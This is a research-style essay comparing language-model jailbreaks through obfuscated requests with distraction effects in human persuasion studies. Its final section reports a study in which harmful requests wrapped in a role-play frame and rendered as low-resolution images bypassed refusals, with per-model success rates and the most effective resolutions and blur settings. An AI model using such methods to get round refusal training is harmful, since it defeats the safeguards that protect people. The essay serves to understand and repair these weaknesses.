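# Distraction and reduced scrutiny as an explanation of language model jailbreaks

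## Jailbreaks, refusal and the comparison with human persuasion

A jailbreak is an input that gets a language model to give help that its developers trained it to refuse. Some jailbreaks obfuscate a request, making it harder to read without changing its meaning. With some of these methods, a model refuses the easy version of a request, answers a moderately hard version, and cannot understand a very hard one. The success rate then follows an inverted U, rising with difficulty to a peak and then falling.

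Psychologists who study persuasion explain this pattern in people by saying that moderate distraction stops a listener from arguing back, while heavy distraction stops the listener from following the message at all. Whether this also explains jailbreaks is an open question. The answer matters somewhat in practice, because failing to check a request the model has understood is a different fault from never having learned to recognise harm in that form, and the two probably need different repairs.

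### How models learn to refuse

A language model generates text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. It is first trained on a very large body of text, which teaches it to continue almost any kind of writing, including harmful writing. Refusal training then teaches it to decline harmful requests.

The simplest version is supervised fine-tuning, in which developers collect prompts with model answers and adjust the network to make those answers more probable. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) gives the quantity that training minimises:

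$$L(\theta) = -\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[\sum_t \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\Big], \qquad D = D_{general} \cup D_{safe}$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ is the target answer, and $\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$ is the probability that the model, with its current parameters $\theta$, assigns to the next token of that answer. The general data pair ordinary instructions with ordinary answers, and the safety data pair harmful prompts with refusals. The formula is the same for both, so the model learns to refuse as it learns to summarise, by imitating examples. What it learns about when to refuse therefore depends heavily on the kinds of harmful prompts in the safety data.

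The training set in *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) pairs 5,000 harmful prompts with refusals and 4,700 harmless prompts with helpful answers. Most of the harmless prompts are everyday instructions, but 200 come from a benchmark of safe requests that resemble dangerous ones and are included to prevent false refusals. *Refuse without Refusal* (Kim and Kim, 2026) illustrates the problem with two questions, "How do I shoot someone?" and "Where can I shoot a good photo?" A model that reacts to the verb will refuse both. To refuse only the first, it has to work out what the user wants, so good refusal already depends on some understanding of the request.

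*Beyond Shallow Alignment* (Nguyen, Dras and Naseem, 2026) compares plain supervised fine-tuning with fine-tuning on written reasoning that justifies a safety decision, and with preference optimisation, which trains on pairs of better and worse answers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes two more methods that developers use, reinforcement learning from human feedback, which favours outputs that human annotators rate highly, and adversarial training, in which developers build their own attacks and train the model to handle them.

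These methods differ in how the training signal reaches the model. Training methods can also differ in what they judge. Traditional refusal training sorts requests into those to answer and those to refuse, according to their apparent intent. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) presents OpenAI's alternative, which scores the answer instead. The reward penalises unsafe outputs in proportion to their severity and otherwise favours helpfulness. This could matter for obfuscated requests, because a model has to decode a request before it can judge its intent, while its own answer is often in plain language however the request is written.

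### What counts as a successful jailbreak

NIST (2025), the American standards institute, defines a jailbreak as a direct prompting attack meant to get round restrictions on a model's outputs, refusal among them. "Direct" means that the attack comes from the person using the system. For measurement one needs something more exact, and Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, a survey of attacks and defences, supply it. They start from a harmful prompt $P_{harm}$ that the model $M$ would normally refuse. A transformation $T$ turns it into a jailbreak prompt, and the model responds:

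$$P_j = T(P_{harm}), \qquad R = M(P_j)$$

The jailbreak succeeds if a judge, human or automated, finds that the response $R$ fulfils the intent of $P_{harm}$. The judge sees only the original prompt, not the altered one, because the alteration may disguise the intent from the judge as well. If the model misreads a garbled request and answers a different question, the attempt therefore counts as a failure.

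Attack success rate is the share of harmful requests in a test set that draw a harmful and usable answer, under a stated judge and number of attempts. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, write a common form of it, which with a fixed limit of $K$ attempts per request is

$$ASR_{J,K} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\big[\text{some attempt } t \le K \text{ has } J(q_i, y_{it}) = 1\big]$$

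where $q_i$ is one of $n$ requests, $y_{it}$ is the model's response on attempt $t$, and $J$ is the judge's verdict. One success in $K$ attempts is enough for a request to count. That makes the number of attempts very important. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability $p$, the chance of at least one success is $1-(1-p)^K$. For $p = 0.01$ this is 1% with a single attempt and about 60% with 90 attempts, although the attack itself is no better.

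The choice of judge matters at least as much. A crude judge searches the response for stock refusal phrases and records a success when it finds none. A stricter one, following a published scoring scheme called StrongREJECT, rates each response for specificity $s$ and convincingness $c$, both from 1 to 5, and computes

$$z = (1-r)\,\frac{s+c-2}{8}$$

with $r = 1$ for a refusal and 0 otherwise. In the version that Nguyen and colleagues use, a score above 0.5 is a success. A response with 4 on both scales scores 0.75 and passes; a vague one with 2 on both scores 0.25 and fails. Now take a request so scrambled that the model returns confused but polite nonsense. The phrase-matching judge records a jailbreak and the stricter judge does not. With the wrong judge, then, the falling side of an inverted U could simply disappear.

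Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that two success rates are comparable only if they estimate quantities that it makes sense to compare, and the measurements are valid estimates of those quantities. In their medical example, comparing two-year survival under a new drug with three-year survival under the old one would not be evidence for the new drug. A curve of success against difficulty is a series of such comparisons, so every point on it needs the same requests, the same judge and the same number of attempts. Even then, the rate doesn't show why an attack succeeds, and Xu and colleagues note that two attacks with similar rates may exploit quite different weaknesses.

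### Arguing back and following along

The explanation from persuasion research depends on two things a listener does with a message. Comprehension is understanding the message's content or request, and counterarguing is producing objections to the message while taking it in. The psychologist William McGuire called comprehension "reception" and the next step, accepting the message, "yielding".

A story in the textbook chapter *Characteristics of Persuasive Settings* (Stiff and Mongeau, 2016) shows the difference. In the 1970s, a student named Jim went to buy a waterbed. After listening to the salesperson for several minutes, he had some doubts about the reliability of the mattress and the heating element. When he could have raised them, a second salesperson walked up and told a tasteless joke. The first then asked whether Jim had any more questions before deciding. Jim remembered his doubts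 and raised them, and the salesperson was visibly disappointed. Friends who had worked in sales later convinced him that such interruptions were deliberate.

If the trick had worked, it would have removed Jim's objections without affecting his understanding of the offer. If he had instead heard the pitch while minding a restless toddler, he might well have caught the price and the promised comfort but been too distracted to wonder about the heater. A salesperson would most like to find him in this state. If the toddler had screamed throughout, Jim would have missed the price and the comfort too, and could not have agreed to an offer he hadn't taken in.

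Distraction, in this literature, is a task or stimulus beside the message that takes up attention. It can impair both comprehension and counterarguing, which affects persuasion in opposite directions. Chaiken (1980) noted that understanding an argument well often helps it to change opinions, but that distraction often helps too, by interfering with critical evaluation. Stiff and Mongeau describe rival theories built on each effect. In cognitive response theories, persuasion depends on the listener's own thoughts, so distraction should make an unwelcome message more persuasive. In information processing theories, the listener must first receive and understand the supporting arguments, so distraction should make the message less persuasive. If both are true at different strengths of distraction, persuasion follows an inverted U, rising and then falling as distraction increases. Experiments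 since the 1960s have tested how far people behave this way.

### The explanation in three claims

A similar idea appears in jailbreak research that does not draw on the persuasion literature. In *Hard to Read, Easy to Jailbreak*, Song, Han and colleagues (2026) study models that read text from images. They propose a "Cognitive Overload" hypothesis that the effort of deciphering a degraded image draws resources away from checking whether the content is safe. They compare this to puns, where a reader busy sounding out the words is late to notice what they mean. When an image is too degraded to read, they argue, the model is safe only because it cannot perceive the instruction.

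A general version needs a term that covers more than images. Processing load is the work needed to read or decode an input, whether that work comes from the message itself or from something beside it. The explanation then amounts to three claims:

1. Load weakens the model's objection before it weakens the model's understanding.
2. Success therefore peaks at a middling load.
3. Heavy load protects only because the model no longer follows the request.

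A little arithmetic makes the connection between them clearer. Let $c$ be the probability that the model understands the request at a given load, and $s$ the probability that it refuses a request it has understood. The attack succeeds when the model understands and does not refuse:

$$\text{success} = c\,(1-s)$$

The following numbers are invented for illustration. For a plain request, with comprehension $c = 0.99$ and refusal $s = 0.98$, the success rate is about 2%. At a moderate load, refusal falls to 0.4 while comprehension is still 0.9, and the success rate rises to 54%. At a heavy load, refusal falls to 0.1, but comprehension falls to 0.05, so the success rate drops below 5%.

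The same formula also produces an inverted U when objection does not weaken first. If refusal and comprehension decline exactly in step, so that $s = c$ at every load, success is $c(1-c)$, which still rises and then falls. But it peaks at only 25%, where the model fails to understand half of the requests. The claim that objection weakens first therefore predicts not just an inverted U but a peak at a load where comprehension is still largely intact. Testing this requires measuring comprehension and attack success on the same inputs.

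If a model under heavy load is protected only by failing to understand the input, a model that reads difficult inputs better loses that protection unless its checking improves by as much.

### What the terms mean when the listener is a model

| In persuasion | In a jailbreak | What a researcher can observe |
|---|---|---|
| Message | Request | The input |
| Distraction | Processing load | How far the input departs from plain text, or what accompanies it |
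| Comprehension | Comprehension | Whether the model can restate or transcribe the request |
| Counterarguing | Scrutiny, the check that leads to refusal | Refusals, written reasoning, internal activity |
| Yielding | Compliance | A harmful and usable answer |

Scrutiny here means any processing in a model that checks whether it should refuse a request. This definition describes the function of the processing and doesn't assume anything like human attention or suspicion. Song and colleagues' phrase "attentional resources" is easy to misread because attention is also the name of a standard component of language models. The glossary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes that component as a method for focusing on the most relevant parts of the input. It is a calculation and doesn't draw on a store of effort that can run low. A standard model also performs roughly the same amount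 of calculation for an easy token as for a hard one. Deciphering a request may still reduce scrutiny, but not because the model gets tired or its mind wanders, so the explanation needs to include some other mechanism.

The term "compliance" needs similar caution, because even among people it can fall short of persuasion. Stiff and Mongeau use it for a change in behaviour without a change in attitude, as when drivers slow down at the sight of a patrol car but think no better of the speed limit. This usage still assumes a private attitude that stays the same. A model's compliance means only that its output contains the requested help. Models usually sample their answers at random, so the same model may comply with a request on one attempt and refuse the identical request on the next. A person who had been persuaded would be unlikely to alternate in this way.

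The comparison with human persuasion is weakest in two places. Counterarguing is a reply to the reasons in a sales pitch, but a harmful request often gives no reasons, and a model can refuse it without putting any objection into words. The load also comes from a different source. Jim's toddler distracts him without making the pitch itself harder to understand, whereas obfuscation makes the request itself harder to understand. Adding load this way therefore also changes the input that the model has to recognise as something it was trained to refuse.

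## What distraction does to persuasion in people

### A speech against fraternities

Research on distraction and persuasion starts with *On Resistance to Persuasive Communications* (Festinger and Maccoby, 1964). Festinger and Maccoby played students a professor's speech against college fraternities. One group watched a film of him delivering it, while the other heard the same speech over *Day of the Painter*, an amusing and unrelated short film. The second group was easier to persuade. Festinger and Maccoby had predicted this, reasoning that people who disagree with a speech silently argue back as they listen, and that an absorbing film makes this harder.

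The two groups differed in other ways, though. Only one of them could see the professor, so a professor who made a poor impression on screen would have produced the same gap. An amusing film may also put people in a generous mood. And Festinger and Maccoby inferred the silent objections from the students' attitudes rather than counting them.

Osterhouse and Brock (1970), in *Distraction Increases Yielding to Propaganda by Inhibiting Counterarguing*, distracted listeners with flashing lights and counted their counterarguments. According to Stiff and Mongeau, listeners who disagreed with the message produced fewer objections when distracted and changed their attitudes more. The explanation depends on this pattern, but the result does not show whether distraction suppresses objections in particular or thoughts of every kind. Testing that requires a message that people would normally agree with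 as they listened.

### Weak and strong arguments at four levels of distraction

In *Distraction Can Enhance or Reduce Yielding to Propaganda*, Petty, Wells and Brock (1976) had 132 students listen to a message with either weak arguments, which are easy to refute, or strong ones. While listening, the students had to keep track of Xs flashing on a screen. The Xs flashed at one of four rates, so the researchers could measure how persuasion changed as distraction increased. Earlier experiments had mostly compared distraction with no distraction.

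| Distraction | Acceptance of the weak message | Arguments recalled, out of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest | −0.84 | 3.8 |
| Second | −0.46 | 4.0 |
| Third | −0.17 | 3.7 |
| Highest | 0.23 | 2.5 |

As distraction increased, the students' agreement with the strong message fell, while their agreement with the weak message rose at every step. Their counterarguments to the weak message dropped from an average of 3.75 to 1.72.

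Over the first three levels, the results closely resemble the account of Jim and the waterbed salesman. Students remembered about as many arguments as before and objected less. At the highest level, recall fell to half of the arguments, but acceptance rose by 0.40, the largest of the three increases. If poor comprehension protects people from persuasion, acceptance should have levelled off or fallen. The study shows no downturn in acceptance, although it is sometimes cited in support of an inverted U.

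One possible reason is that a student who has forgotten half of the arguments can still know what the speaker is recommending and agree with it. When the arguments are bad, missing a few of them may even help the speaker. If so, the Xs never flashed fast enough to hide the recommendation, and the experiment stopped short of the levels of distraction at which persuasion would start to fall. This is a guess about what the students understood, because a recall score doesn't separate the recommendation from the arguments for it.

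The distinction matters for jailbreaks because a harmful request is more like the recommendation than the arguments. A model that misses half of a request may be unable to carry it out. The curve could therefore start to fall sooner, and fall more steeply, for a model reading an obfuscated request than for a student half-listening to a speech.

The relative sizes of the two declines fit better with the idea that objection weakens first. From the lowest to the highest level of distraction, counterarguments to the weak message fell by 54%, while recall fell by 34%. These percentages are only a rough guide, because objections and remembered arguments have no common unit. With two messages and four levels of distraction, each combination also had only about 16 students, which is few by current standards.

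Stiff and Mongeau, however, write that this experiment found no positive relationship between distraction and the production of favourable thoughts and counterarguments, and they count this against the theory. The figures in the experiment's original paper should take precedence over their account. In those figures, counterarguments to the weak message fell by more than half, and a decrease is what the theory predicts.

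### Distraction suppresses the dominant response

Petty, Wells and Brock concluded from the opposite effects on the two messages that distraction interferes with whichever response a message would otherwise have provoked most. It therefore makes a message more persuasive if the listener would mainly have objected, and less persuasive if the listener would mainly have agreed.

A simple calculation, with invented numbers, shows how one process can do both. Suppose a listener's attitude depends on favourable thoughts $f$ minus unfavourable thoughts $u$, and that distraction leaves only a fraction $k$ of each:

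$$A = k\,(f - u)$$

A weak message might produce one favourable thought and four unfavourable ones, so that without distraction ($k = 1$) the attitude is −3. Halving all the thoughts moves it to −1.5. A strong message with four favourable thoughts and one unfavourable one goes from 3 to 1.5. Distraction can have this effect without singling out objections, because the weak message produces more of them and so loses more when all thoughts are halved.

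In this version of the rule, more distraction always moves the attitude closer to zero. Acceptance of an unwelcome message therefore rises and then levels off. An inverted U requires a separate process that lowers acceptance at high distraction, and loss of comprehension is the obvious candidate.

A trained model's dominant response to a plainly harmful request is to refuse, so the rule implies that load should make compliance more likely. The dominant response to an ordinary request is to help, so load should also make the model less helpful with those requests, which a theory about objections alone would not predict. A researcher who tested only harmful requests would miss this second effect and might mistake a general disruption for a specific failure of safety.

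### Effort justification

The subtitle of the 1976 paper names a rival explanation, effort justification. It comes from cognitive dissonance theory, which holds that people feel discomfort when their beliefs and actions conflict, and that they change their beliefs to reduce it. Following a speech while Xs keep flashing takes effort. A listener who has made that effort may decide that the speech must have been worth it, and agree with it more.

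Effort justification explains the weak-message result about as well as thought disruption does. It fits the highest level of distraction better, where listening was presumably hardest and acceptance greatest. But tracking Xs takes the same effort whatever the quality of the arguments, so effort justification predicts that distraction will make the strong message more persuasive too, and distraction made it less persuasive. The strong message is therefore the more informative half of the experiment, although the weak one gets most of the attention.

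Effort might still have contributed to the rise for the weak message, but recent work gives some reason to doubt dissonance theory, which underlies that explanation. The Association for Psychological Science's *Multilab Replication Challenges Long-held Theories on Cognitive Dissonance* reports on a large test of induced compliance, a procedure in which researchers get people to act against their own opinions. Dissonance theory predicts that people change their attitudes when they feel they acted freely. In the test, attitudes changed whether or not people had acted freely. This is only indirect evidence against effort justification, because induced compliance is a different procedure from listening under distraction.

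Willem Sleegers, one of the replication's lead authors, noted that many established findings about dissonance come from decades-old papers whose studies were neither preregistered nor checked for adequate sample size. The classic distraction experiments are just as old, so their results deserve similar caution until someone repeats the experiments on a larger scale.

### Why objections might be the first to go

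The dominant-response rule describes what distraction does to a listener's thoughts, but it doesn't explain why distraction would disrupt those thoughts more easily than comprehension. Albarracin and Wyer (2001), in *Elaborative and Nonelaborative Processing of a Behavior-Related Communication*, offer two reasons. They argue that when one mental step can't begin until another has finished, distraction is likely to disrupt the later step more. They also expect it to disrupt effortful activity more than easy activity. Objecting to an argument usually comes after understanding it and takes more effort, so distraction should disrupt objections first.

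They describe the later steps with a formula from earlier research on attitudes:

$$A_B = \sum_i b_i e_i$$

Here $A_B$ is a person's attitude towards some behaviour, $b_i$ is how likely the person thinks it is to have consequence $i$, and $e_i$ is how good or bad that consequence would be. Take a student deciding whether to vote for a compulsory final examination, with likelihood rated from 0 to 10 and desirability from −5 to +5. A higher starting salary might get a likelihood of 6 and a desirability of 4, contributing 24. Extra work might get 9 and −3, contributing −27. The total is −3, a slight inclination to vote no. To reach this total, the student has to understand each claim, judge its likelihood and desirability, and combine the results. If the message doesn't mention extra work, the student also has to think of it unprompted.

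In their first experiment, Albarracin and Wyer followed 83 students through this process. The students read a newsletter that used either strong or weak arguments to support such an examination. One strong version promised higher starting salaries and a better reputation for the university. A weak one argued that the examinations would improve performance by making students more anxious. While reading, all the students heard quiet background noise from a coffee shop, and the high-distraction group also heard a loud conversation between a man and a woman getting to know each other. Everyone could read the text only once, so that distracted readers couldn't make up for the noise by rereading.

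The researchers had asked 67 other students to read the message without the distraction and list their thoughts, to find out what objections readers might think of on their own. The seven most common thoughts were all about harmful consequences, such as more work or good students failing. Objecting was therefore the most common response to the proposal, and readers had to think of most of the objections themselves.

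Before the reading, the researchers also altered the students' moods by having each one write a letter about a very happy or a very infuriating experience, then drink either Coke or bitter tonic water. Across three experiments, readers who could concentrate based their attitudes on the consequences, roughly as the formula describes. Distracted readers were more likely to rely on how they felt, and they then adjusted their beliefs about the consequences to match the attitude they had formed. Distraction also reduced the influence of argument quality, but not when readers had more time to think. This agrees with the 1976 result, which came from a different laboratory and used a visual distraction instead of an audible one.

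The findings on mood suggest that distraction may do more than block a listener's objections. A distracted person still needs some basis for a decision and will use whatever is readily available. Festinger and Maccoby's amusing film could have worked partly in this way. If so, distraction would make people depend more on the cues around the message rather than make them more agreeable in general, and whether that helps the speaker would depend on the cues.

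The best-known theory of this kind is Richard Petty and John Cacioppo's elaboration likelihood model. It distinguishes a central route to persuasion, in which people think about the arguments, from a peripheral route, in which they respond to cues such as a speaker's likeability. Simply Psychology's *Elaboration Likelihood Model*, an introductory guide, cites Carpenter's 2015 meta-analysis of 134 effects, which broadly supports the theory's central prediction. It also describes the serious criticism that researchers seldom measure directly how much a person has thought about a message. They usually infer it from whether strong arguments persuaded the person more than weak ones, which is the result that the amount of thinking is meant to explain.

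Jailbreak research can easily become circular in the same way. If the only evidence that an obfuscated request reduced scrutiny is that it succeeded, "reduced scrutiny" merely restates the success. The 1976 experiment at least partly avoided this problem by counting participants' counterarguments.

### Buller's review of 38 studies

Buller's 1986 meta-analysis statistically combined the results of 38 distraction experiments. The overall results are much less favourable to the counterarguing explanation than those of the famous experiments.

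Buller distinguished between distractions caused by the speaker's own behaviour and distractions unrelated to the communication. Unrelated distractions, such as a flashing light, generally reduced attitude change by reducing comprehension. Buller found little support for the hypothesis that they increase persuasion by blocking counterarguments. The effect of unrelated distractions was "moderate at best".

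Distractions that come from the speaker, such as standing too close or using intense language, work differently because they draw attention to the speaker. Stiff and Mongeau report Buller's finding that these distractions increased persuasion slightly when the speaker was highly credible (an average correlation of 0.15) and decreased it slightly when the speaker was not (−0.10). Their correlations with counterarguing and recall were practically zero, so a distraction can change how persuasive a message is without affecting either of the two processes in the usual explanation.

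Stiff and Mongeau add that distraction had a consistently stronger negative relationship with comprehension than with counterarguing. Taken at face value, this counts against the idea that objection weakens first, because it suggests that an average distraction reduces listeners' understanding of a message more than their resistance to it.

There are two reasons not to take it quite at face value. One is that counterarguments are hard to measure, and Buller thought that the hypothesis may not have had a fair test for this reason. A comprehension test has right answers. To count counterarguments, a researcher typically asks people to write down their objections afterwards. Some will have forgotten theirs, and others will think of new ones now that the distraction has stopped. Random error of this kind makes a relationship look weaker than it is. If $r$ is the true correlation between distraction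 and some outcome, and $\rho$ is the reliability of the outcome measure (1 for a perfect measure, 0 for pure noise), the observed correlation is about

$$r_{obs} = r\sqrt{\rho}$$

Suppose distraction had a true correlation of −0.40 with both comprehension and counterarguing. If the comprehension test had a reliability of 0.81 and the list of objections had a reliability of 0.36, a researcher would observe correlations of −0.36 and −0.24. Distraction would appear to reduce comprehension more than counterarguing, even though the true correlations were equal. These numbers are only an illustration. Poor measurement leaves the question more open than the averages suggest, but it doesn't make a weak result strong.

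The other reason is that averages can hide these patterns. Under the dominant-response rule, distraction helps weak messages and hurts strong ones, so a collection of studies with many strong messages will show a negative effect overall. Averaging can also hide a curve. If persuasion scores were 2 with no distraction, 5 with moderate distraction and 2 with heavy distraction, the correlation between distraction and persuasion would be zero, even though the scores form an inverted U.

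According to Stiff and Mongeau, several researchers have noted that only quite substantial distractions are likely to lower comprehension enough to make a message less effective. As distraction increases, people might therefore start objecting less to a message while they can still follow it well, but this finding doesn't prove that they do.

### When the message itself is hard to follow

In nearly all of these experiments, the distraction is separate from the message. The nearest human comparison to obfuscation is a message in difficult language. Stiff and Mongeau describe a 1976 experiment by Shelly Chaiken and Alice Eagly, who wrote one version of a message with sophisticated vocabulary and another that was easier to understand but otherwise equivalent. Students received one version on video, on audio or in writing.

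Students understood the easy version equally well in every medium. They understood the difficult version best in writing, where they could reread hard sentences, and they also found it most persuasive in that form. Persuasion therefore rose with comprehension, and there was no sign that students who struggled with the language became less critical and more compliant.

This is one experiment, and its difficult version may have been too hard or not hard enough to reveal a peak. Still, it is a reason to be cautious about applying findings on flashing lights to scrambled text. A listener distracted by lights can still hear a clear sentence between flashes, but one who doesn't know the words will have trouble with every sentence. Difficult wording could well reduce comprehension and criticism together, or reduce comprehension first.

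In a contrasting courtroom example, Simply Psychology suggests that when an expert witness uses impenetrable jargon, jurors may stop trying to assess the evidence and instead judge the witness by credentials or confidence. They can do this because a witness has credentials to judge. Like Albarracin and Wyer's readers, who relied on their mood, the jurors replace a hard basis for judgement with an easier one, which then determines whether the difficult message becomes more or less persuasive.

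### Televisions and tablets

More recent research has mostly studied an ordinary form of distraction, using several media at once. Jeong and Hwang's *Media Multitasking Effects on Cognitive vs. Attitudinal Outcomes* (2016) combined 49 such studies and found that multitasking had a negative effect on cognitive outcomes but a positive effect on attitudes and other measures of persuasion. In a 2012 experiment by the same two researchers, multitasking reduced both comprehension and counterarguing, which may explain why people who take in less of a message can be more persuaded by it.

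This is almost the opposite of Buller's conclusion about unrelated distractions. An inverted U could reconcile the two if everyday multitasking is a mild distraction on the rising side of the curve and many laboratory distractions were severe enough to be on the falling side. This is speculation, because nobody has put the two sets of studies on a common scale of difficulty, and they also differ in their messages, decades and measures. Multitasking itself can involve very different amounts of distraction. Jeong and Hwang found that it impaired cognitive performance more when people had less control over the media, when the tasks were unrelated and when they were physically far apart.

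*The Underlying Mechanisms of Multiscreening Effects* (Segijn, Voorveld and Smit, 2016) measured both processes in the same people. In a laboratory furnished as a living room, some of the 182 students watched television while using a programme guide on a tablet. The others used the two devices one after the other, or used only one. Both the commercial break and the tablet carried advertising for SodaStream, a brand not well known in the Netherlands.

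Students who used both screens at once had a 24% chance of recognising the brand name in a list, compared with 57% for the other students. They also took longer to identify the brand's logo as it emerged from visual noise. On average, they gave 1.22 reasons not to buy the product, compared with 1.91 for students who used the devices one after the other, 1.67 for those with only the television, and 1.40 for those with only the tablet.

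Segijn and colleagues then estimated how far each change accounted for students' opinions of the brand. The calculation multiplies the effect of using two screens on the intermediate step by the effect of that step on the opinion:

$$\text{through counterarguments: } (-0.58)\times(-0.25) \approx +0.14$$

$$\text{through recognition: } (-1.89)\times 0.12 \approx -0.23$$

Having fewer objections improved the students' opinion of the brand, and finding the brand harder to recognise worsened it. In a model that included both, the estimates were +0.14 and −0.24, so the loss was larger than the gain. Enjoyment, a third possible explanation, did not differ between the groups. Their average opinions of the brand did not differ significantly either, as one would expect from two modest effects in opposite directions.

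This is probably the closest the human research comes to measuring the two processes at once, and it supports the view that both are real. The evidence for causation is weaker than the arithmetic suggests, because the researchers assigned students to screens but did not assign them a number of objections. They also asked students for their opinion of the brand before asking for reasons not to buy it, and a student who already liked the brand would naturally have listed fewer reasons. Albarracin and Wyer found that distracted readers formed their attitudes first and their beliefs afterward.

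Segijn and colleagues also suggest that objecting to an advertisement takes general mental capacity, which any second task uses up, while recognising the brand suffers mainly when both tasks need the same sense, as when someone watches two screens. Someone reading a newspaper with the radio on might therefore raise fewer objections but still take in most of the message. If they are right, the way persuasion changes with distraction depends on the kind of distraction as well as the amount. Obfuscation would then suit a persuader poorly, because it always makes the message itself harder to read.

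*A Meta-Analysis into Multiscreening and Advertising Effectiveness* (2019), a later and narrower review of advertising seen while using more than one screen, also found a negative effect on cognitive outcomes. But where Jeong and Hwang found a persuasive benefit, it found no overall effect on people's feelings about what was advertised. It identified resistance, attention and enjoyment as processes through which a second screen affects memory and persuasion. Distraction may therefore reduce resistance without changing the final result, because people also miss part of the advertisement.

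Interruptions are a milder form of distraction, closer to what happened to Jim in the waterbed shop. Stiff and Mongeau describe five studies by Kupor and Tormala (2015), who paused a video as if it were loading, or had an accomplice break into a presentation to ask for directions. People who experienced an interruption had more favourable thoughts about the message and stronger intentions to act on it. Kupor and Tormala put this down to curiosity about what was coming next, but Stiff and Mongeau point out that blocked counterarguments would produce the same results. The benefit is unsurprising because an interruption stops the message as well as the thinking, so the listener misses little of it.

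### Where the peak has been observed

An experiment needs at least three levels of distraction to show an inverted U in people, but most of the research only compares distraction with no distraction.

Rosenblatt (1966), in *Persuasion as a function of varying amounts of distraction*, comes closest to showing that persuasion rises with moderate distraction and falls when distraction is strong. Four groups heard the same message. One saw no slides, one saw irrelevant slides chosen to be moderately distracting, and two saw slides chosen to be strongly distracting. The moderately distracted group was significantly more persuaded than the group with no slides and only one of the two strongly distracted groups. The evidence for the rise is therefore clear, but the evidence for the fall is partial.

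Rosenblatt also found that people who saw no slides were more suspicious that the speaker was trying to persuade them. The rise in persuasion may therefore have a second cause. A distracted listener may raise fewer objections because objecting takes effort, or may not notice that there is anything to resist. The equivalent in a model would be failing to identify a request as one it should check, which is a different fault from checking it badly.

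The 1976 experiment with flashing Xs conflicts with Rosenblatt's partial peak, because acceptance of the weak message was still rising at the highest level of distraction. That experiment also had more levels than Rosenblatt's, counted objections and tested recall. Both results could be true if Rosenblatt's strong distractions were heavier, but there is no common measure for comparing flashing Xs with irrelevant slides. Textbook summaries tend to leave out this disagreement. Simply Psychology, for example, credits the increase in agreement to "a moderate distraction" and cites the 1976 paper, where the greatest increase came at the highest level.

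The inverted U in people is therefore largely an inference, because almost no single experiment has tested the same message across both the rise and the fall. The rise has reasonable support for messages that people would otherwise resist, although the reviews disagree about how often it appears. The fall has support from studies in which distraction reduced both recall and agreement. Persuasion must fall when distraction is extreme, but almost any theory predicts this, including McGuire's. There is very little direct evidence for the more specific claim that persuasion peaks while people still understand nearly everything, and the best experiment on the rise found the most agreement among students who could recall only half of the arguments.

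## How jailbreak success rises and falls with difficulty

Jailbreak research has curves that show success rising and then falling as difficulty increases. Researchers can get these curves by running the same requests on a language model at many levels of difficulty. Persuasion research mostly lacks curves that cover both the rise and the fall, because testing more levels of distraction requires more volunteers. The two clearest jailbreak curves come from an experiment with low-resolution images of text and another with an encoding of adjustable difficulty.

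### Requests shown as low-resolution images

Song and colleagues put 770 harmful requests into a role-play frame and rendered each one as an image of text at nine resolutions, from 15 to 300 dots per inch (DPI). The type is nearly 40 pixels tall at 300 DPI and about four at 30 DPI. They measured jailbreak success on these images and also asked the models to transcribe them, as a rough measure of comprehension.

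At 30 DPI or below, the models could read almost nothing and gave almost no harmful help. Jailbreak success peaked between 45 and 150 DPI, depending on the model. At 200 DPI and above, transcription was nearly perfect and success was much lower than at the peak. Load increases as resolution falls, so success follows an inverted U as load increases.

| Model | Success as text | Peak success as image | Resolution at peak | Characters read correctly at peak |
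|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.0% | 42.9% | 60 DPI | 92.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 12.7% | 32.5% | 60 DPI | 84.9% |
| Doubao Seed 1.6 | 17.3% | 47.1% | 60 DPI | 77.7% |
| Qwen3-VL 235B | 31.4% | 67.4% | 45 DPI | 96.5% |
| Qwen3-VL 32B | 36.7% | 86.2% | 60 DPI | 95.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 47.5% | 57.5% | 150 DPI | 98.1% |
| Intern-S1 | 90.8% | 95.0% | 150 DPI | 91.1% |

The last column matters most for the explanation from persuasion research. If refusal and comprehension declined at exactly the same rate, jailbreak success would peak at only 25%, as calculated earlier. Every model in the table peaked above that while still reading more than three quarters of the characters, so in this experiment refusal weakened well before reading ability did.

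The formula from the first section, success = $c\,(1-s)$, gives an idea of how much. If Claude Sonnet 4.5's transcription score stands in for its probability of understanding a request, then

$$0.429 = 0.92\,(1-s), \qquad s \approx 0.53$$

By this estimate, the model refused only about half of the requests it understood, although none of them had succeeded as text. The estimate is crude because the share of characters a model reads correctly is not the probability that it understands the request. A reader can often follow a sentence with a tenth of its letters wrong, but one misread word can change the meaning of a request.

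The falling side of the curve is much less detailed. Jailbreak success on Qwen3-VL 235B peaked at 45 DPI, and at 30 DPI, the next setting down, the model could read almost nothing. Because nearly all of the decline happened between these two settings, we learn little from the experiment about half-legible text, where a model might recognise the topic of a request but miss the details.

Gemini 2.5 Flash and Intern-S1 scored only slightly higher than they had with plain text. Intern-S1 already complied with nine in ten of the framed requests in plain text, so there were few refusals left for load to remove.

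The kind of degradation also made a large difference. In a separate comparison, blurring raised success on Qwen3-VL from 8.1% to 64.9%, but none of the five other kinds raised it above 17.8%. Noise raised it to 12.9%, and covering parts of the text raised it to 14.7%. The pattern on Doubao was similar. Song and colleagues describe the effect as consistent across perturbations, which is true of its direction but not its size.

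### What the role-play frame contributes

All the figures in the table above come from requests framed as role-play, which can by itself weaken a model's refusals. Song and colleagues repeated the test on two models without the role-play.

| Model | No frame, sharp image | No frame, degraded image | Frame, sharp image | Frame, degraded image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL | 3.1% | 11.7% | 35.1% | 67.4% |
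| Doubao | 3.5% | 9.2% | 5.2% | 47.1% |

They conclude that low resolution exposes a weakness that exists without the frame. Success did rise in both models without the frame, but by only 8.6 percentage points on Qwen3-VL, compared with 32.3 points with it. The larger figure therefore measures the effect of poor legibility when the frame is already helping the request, rather than its effect alone.

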